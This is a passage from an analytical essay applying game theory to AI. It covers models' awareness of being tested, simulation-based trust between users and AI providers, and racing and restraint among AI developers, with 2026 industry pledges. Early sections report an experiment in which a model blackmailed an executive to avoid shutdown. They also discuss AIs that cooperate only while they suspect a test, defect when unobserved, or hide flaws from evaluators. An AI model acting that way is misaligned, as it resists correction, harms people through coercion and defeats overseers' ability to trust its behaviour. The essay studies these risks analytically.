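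Some of this ability may come from superficial clues. Li and colleagues found that models from every family rated records written by Claude models as more like real use than records written by others. Their collection came from public sources and may not match what any company's models see in practice. They also asked the models directly, so a model that hid its suspicions would have seemed worse at recognizing tests than it was.

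*The Simulation Gambit* predicts that more intelligent AIs will cooperate, but intelligence also seems to help a model tell when it is being tested, which would reduce the doubt that is supposed to make it cooperate. Better tests could reverse this trend, so the outcome depends on whether tests improve faster than models' ability to detect them.

The experiment that the essay cites as evidence that AI systems want to survive raises another problem. A model with access to a fictional company's email learned that the company planned to shut it down. It also found that an executive was having an affair, and threatened to reveal it unless he cancelled the shutdown. If the model doubted that the situation was real, the doubt didn't stop it from making the threat.

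To its credit, the essay makes predictions. One is that by 2027 the most advanced models will flag more than 15% of their own high-stakes outputs as possibly misaligned. Another is that more capable AI systems will cooperate more, which experiments with games have not consistently found. The essay also predicts that the first AI with general human-level ability will mention simulation unprompted in its private reasoning. Models already mention ordinary tests in this way. But a model that mentions a test may be deciding to behave well or working out how to pass, so mentions alone wouldn't confirm the theory.

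### When simulating an AI builds trust

Developers or customers can gain from simulating an AI if it can't tell the simulation from the real situation. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to learn in advance what the other will do.

In the main example, Alice can let an AI from a company called Bobble manage her savings of $100,000, or she can walk away, in which case neither she nor Bobble gains anything. If she uses the AI and it cooperates, Alice and Bobble each gain $25,000. If Bobble has told the AI to defect, Alice loses her $100,000 and Bobble gains $150,000. Without simulation, Alice walks away, because Bobble would gain more by cheating her if she trusted it.

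Now suppose Alice can simulate the AI for $7,000 before she decides. In one equilibrium, she simulates it five-sixths of the time and trusts it blindly the rest of the time. Bobble has the AI cooperate 93% of the time and defect the other 7%. A defection succeeds only when Alice trusts blindly, so it earns Bobble an average of $150,000/6, or $25,000, the same as cooperation. Alice averages $16,250 whether she simulates or trusts blindly. Both do much better than if she had walked away.

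Lowering the simulation's cost to $1,000 would reduce Bobble's defection rate to 1%, and Alice would average $23,750. She would still simulate five times in six, because that share depends on Bobble's payoffs and not on the simulation's cost.

Simulation doesn't guarantee trust, however. In another equilibrium, Alice expects the AI to defect at least 72% of the time and walks away without paying to check.

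Kovařík and colleagues proved that if lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, and simulating takes little enough from the simulator's payoff, then simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players than any equilibrium without simulation. In other games, simulation can hurt both players. Suppose two partners could build a profitable business, and the first would protect the profits with a password. If the second can simulate the first, the second can learn the password and steal the money. The first partner foresees this and refuses to start the business.

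The results also depend on the AI being unable to recognise a simulation, or unable to act differently if it does. Suppose Bobble's AI recognises a simulation 80% of the time, cooperates when it does, and otherwise defects. Even if Alice always simulated, the AI would pass 80% of the time and earn Bobble an average of $120,000, compared with $25,000 from honest cooperation. A single check would deter defection only if the AI recognised no more than one simulation in six. To deter this AI, Alice would need nine independent simulations, which would cost $63,000, more than the $25,000 she can gain.

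Kovařík and colleagues expect this condition to become harder to meet as AI systems grow more capable and the situations more complicated. Bobble could also show Alice one program and use another, and Alice could not discover this by simulating the first.

### Behaving well because someone may be watching

An AI that cooperates because it fears being tested can have the same record as one that shares its developer's aims. With payoffs of 15, 10, 0 and −5 and a penalty of −100 for defecting in a test, the fearful AI cooperates whenever it thinks the chance that it is being tested is above 4.3%. It will pass every test that leaves its estimate above that level. The two systems behave differently only once the fearful one is confident enough that no one is testing it, which is when its developer is least able to respond.

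Researchers can look for the difference by altering the internal activity linked to a model's awareness of being tested. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which this changed the model's safety-relevant behaviour. If a model behaves worse when it no longer detects a test, some of its earlier good behaviour depended on detecting one. Ordinary tests wouldn't reveal this, however many the model passed.

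Fear of a test also discourages only the defections that testers would notice. Suppose an AI is certain that it is being tested, but the testers have only a 2% chance of finding a flaw it hides. It still does better by hiding the flaw, whereas an AI that shared the testers' aims would want them to find it.

Deterrence can still be useful. A developer who can't yet tell whether an AI shares the developer's aims may get honest work from it as long as the AI thinks a test is likely enough. The developer then has to keep the AI's estimate of that likelihood high in every situation where a defection would do serious harm, including situations that no test has copied.

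## Does repetition lead rival AI developers to restrain one another?

Rival AI developers can restrain one another if they all prefer joint caution to a race, if each soon notices when another speeds up, and if none is close to a lead that would end the rivalry. In 2026, leading companies matched some of each other's safety promises, but those promises did not limit how fast they could develop AI.

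### Caution and speed

Suppose two developers each choose between caution (cooperation) and speed (defection) in every round, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Retaliation can then sustain caution if δ is at least 0.5.

AI may add a danger that these payoffs leave out. Suppose each developer that chooses speed adds a chance d of a disaster that wipes out both sides' payoffs for that round and ends the game. If δ is 0.9 and the other developer always stays cautious, constant caution is worth 30. One round of speed followed by caution is worth (1−d)(5+27), or 32(1−d), so constant caution is better if d is above 2/32, or 6.25%.

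Above that level, each developer prefers caution if the other is cautious, even without the threat of retaliation, but prefers speed if the other chooses speed. The game is therefore a stag hunt. Below 6.25%, a developer gains by racing ahead of a rival that never responds, and only retaliation can stop it.

A decisive lead, one that rivals can't overturn, shortens the game. If there is a 10% chance in each round that somebody gains one, the rivalry lasts ten rounds on average, compared with two rounds if the chance is 50%. When fewer rounds are expected, the threat of retaliation is weaker, and a disaster would also wipe out fewer future payoffs.

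| Continuation probability δ | Expected rounds | Disaster risk above which caution is better against a cautious rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.25% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.7% |

Writers disagree about which game real developers are playing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats competition between national economies as a prisoner's dilemma, assuming that each cares more about its lead over the other than about safety. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for language models, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and adopting safe practices as a stag hunt. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing isn't in a racer's own interest, partly because it makes rivals more likely to race.

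The game can also change as risk builds up. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two companies each earn 2 points a round if both are unsafe and 1 if both are safe, so a single round poses no dilemma. But unsafe choices add to a company's risk of losing everything at the end. Over the whole race, two safe companies expect 59 points each, while two unsafe ones expect 68 times their chance of avoiding that loss. If the risk is above about 13%, both therefore do better when both are safe.

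### What rivals know about each other's abilities

More information about rivals can make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race that happens only once. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster.

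A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 after a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity", so a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. For two teams with enmity 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster.

| What each team knows | μ = 1 | μ = 2 | μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 33% | 8% |
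| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% | 23% |

A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to improve its chances. A leader that knows its rival is close also cuts safety, to stay ahead, so a leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of only 0.3. Teams that know neither team's capability can't tell whether they are in either position. How these levels of knowledge rank by risk also depends on enmity. If enmity is 0.5 and μ is 1, the risk is 56% when teams know only their own capability and 42% when they also know their rival's.

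Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to this model and varied how decisive a small lead is. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1 and a 99% chance when it is 50. The race was safer when states knew both sides' capabilities than when each knew only its own, unless decisiveness was high. In one example, the ranking reversed at a decisiveness of 6, where a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. States compete less when they discover a wide gap but cut safety to win when they discover a narrow one.

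Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. After the launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the United States how advanced the Soviet satellite programme was, the United States put more emphasis on speed. In the missile race, American officials wrongly believed they were far behind and built rapidly. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The missile case fits the model only loosely, because states in the model know the true odds.

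In both models, teams cannot reward or punish a rival later. Ignorance makes the races safer by reducing the gain from cutting corners once, not by leading teams to reciprocate.

### Short races and long ones

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) did include reciprocity in *To regulate or not*. Some of their simulated teams are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others play tit-for-tat, starting safe and then copying the other team's last move. Unsafe teams work faster and avoid the cost of safety, but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. Teams share a small benefit each round, and the first to finish wins a large prize.

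In a short race, the prize matters most. Suppose unsafe teams work 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, and each payoff is measured as a share of the prize per unit of time. A safe team gets 0.5 against another safe team and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe team that avoids a setback gets 1.5 against a safe team and 0.75 against another unsafe one.

Two safe teams therefore do better than two unsafe ones if the risk of a setback is above 1 − 0.5/0.75, or 33%. But against a rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe, safety is the better choice only if the risk is above 1 − 0.5/2.25, or 78%. When the risk is between 33% and 78%, unsafe development spreads even though everyone would do better if all teams were safe.

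Conditional teams don't change these thresholds because they respond one round late, and by then the unsafe team has a lead that it keeps until the end. Han and colleagues found that safe and conditional teams took over in much longer races, where the benefits from each round outweigh the final prize. But they assumed that a conditional team always sees whether its rival was safe.

Outside punishment can help when retaliation comes too late. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) extends a model of this kind by letting teams pledge to act safely. The pledges improve the outcome in short races if other teams or an institution punish those who break them.

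### Seeing a rival speed up

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two companies that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a racing company. If the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both face a risk of disaster that would end their profits for good.

If the danger is low enough, each company gains by racing, so neither can be relied on to keep pace with safety research ("pacing"). At intermediate levels of danger, racing and pacing are both equilibria. If the danger is high, a company does better to slow down for a while even when its rival always races, so constant racing is no longer an equilibrium. Faster safety research and greater patience both favour pacing.

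The companies can also sustain pacing with grim trigger, a strategy of racing forever once either company departs from the plan. Fudenberg and Koh proved that, when the danger is low enough for this threat to be credible, the strategy works if and only if both companies prefer permanent pacing to permanent racing.

The threat is weaker if companies can hide their progress. Suppose safety research advances at half the speed of racing and companies reveal new models six months after building them. A company that secretly races can gain three months' worth of full-speed work before its rival can respond. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing may survive only if the delay is short enough.

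This doesn't contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who study a different kind of information. In their model, teams run a single race and learn beforehand who is weak and who is close behind. Fudenberg and Koh's model lets companies learn about each other's moves while they can still respond, as in the theory of monitoring.

In the working paper *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) is more pessimistic about voluntary restraint. Gan models three developers who each devote a fixed share of their computing power, which they choose, to research that makes AI more capable. Each gets the full benefit of finishing sooner but counts only a third of the danger it adds. The numbers are illustrative, including the 75% chance of catastrophe if all three race.

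| | Share of computing power for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 75% |
| One restrains itself | 0.06% for that one, 35% for the others | 57% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 6% |

One developer's restraint achieves only 27% of the reduction that the common rule would. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed wouldn't hold, because each developer would gain by speeding up again. In Gan's model, though, the developers choose their shares only once, so nobody can punish a broken pledge. The result therefore shows how little restraint achieves without reciprocity. Fudenberg and Koh's result shows when the threat of a race could support restraint.

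Gan also found that developers would slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published their findings immediately, because none could then get ahead. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can use what they publish.

### Does shared uncertainty make agreement easier?

*Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that repetition does lead rival AI developers to restrain one another. Nobody can predict which research will succeed or be sure what a rival knows, so no country can count on winning the race, and all of them should find more agreements acceptable.

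Uncertainty about who would win doesn't by itself widen the range of bargains both sides would accept. In Salib and Goldstein's example of a war that destroys 20% of all resources, the range of acceptable divisions is 20 percentage points wide whether the sides are evenly matched or one has a 90% chance of winning. Uncertainty does make the likely bargain more equal.

The range does widen if the sides dislike risk. Suppose a race for a prize of 100 carries a 20% risk of destroying it, and each side values an amount by its square root, so that 100 is only twice as good as 25. If each side has an even chance of winning, racing is worth as much to it as receiving 16 for certain. Each side would therefore accept any split that gives it at least 16, so one side's share can be anywhere from 16 to 84. If that side were sure to win as long as the prize survived, it would need at least 64.

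Uncertainty can also help the two sides agree by making them less overconfident. If each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning and cares only about its average payoff, each demands 56, and no division satisfies both. But uncertainty can make agreement impossible if it lets each side believe what it likes.

An acceptable agreement must also give both sides a reason to keep it. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) analysed a pact in which the trailing side gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When technological leadership is very valuable, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two sides is moderate.

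### The pledges of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The old pledge resembled the strategy of always cooperating, since it held whatever rivals did.

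The new condition depends on rivals' positions more than on their conduct. A rival that slows down makes a pause by Anthropic more likely, but so does one that falls behind. Rivals can read the policy, but they can't easily check whether the safeguards are adequate or how Anthropic judges its lead. Breaking the old pledge would mainly have damaged Anthropic's reputation, and the company could avoid an outright breach by changing the policy openly. The change is consistent with both a company protecting its own position and Gan's finding that restraint by one developer achieves little.

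In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Critics warned that government intervention could protect established companies from competition.

These statements may have made each company more confident that the others would accept a slowdown, which matters in a stag hunt. But they didn't specify a pace of development, so rivals had nothing definite to check and could hardly catch a company in a breach. A company that expects to gain from a general slowdown would also call for one out of self-interest.

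The companies came closer to reciprocity over outside evaluators. Anthropic committed to having independent evaluators work inside the company, and Altman then pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported in September 2026. But the pledge could have served OpenAI's own interest, for instance by reassuring regulators and customers.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that such evaluators could make pacing easier to sustain by revealing progress before a model's release. But an evaluator who reports only to the host company doesn't help rivals respond sooner, because they must learn what the evaluator finds. Rivals would probably notice if a company expelled its evaluators, and could expel theirs in return, but that would punish secrecy and might not slow development. Emery-Xu and colleagues' results also suggest that, if a small lead is decisive, showing companies how close they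 are could make them less careful.

On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan describes its four layers of protection as internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of AI development. It also doesn't require companies to publish their audits, so a rival may not learn of a breach. A company that broke the accord would lose some goodwill with the government and the public.

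In Gan's model, raising the share of computing power used for safety from 5% to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. The developers offset part of the gain by racing harder, putting 75% of their computing power into capability research instead of 50%. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4%.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Meetings could help them notice when someone stops cooperating, though Gan points out that such meetings may raise competition concerns. The six companies may have signed together because each was willing to accept controls if the others did, or because each wanted to please the same government. Stronger evidence of reciprocity would be a company that slowed down because a rival had, and sped up again when the rival did.
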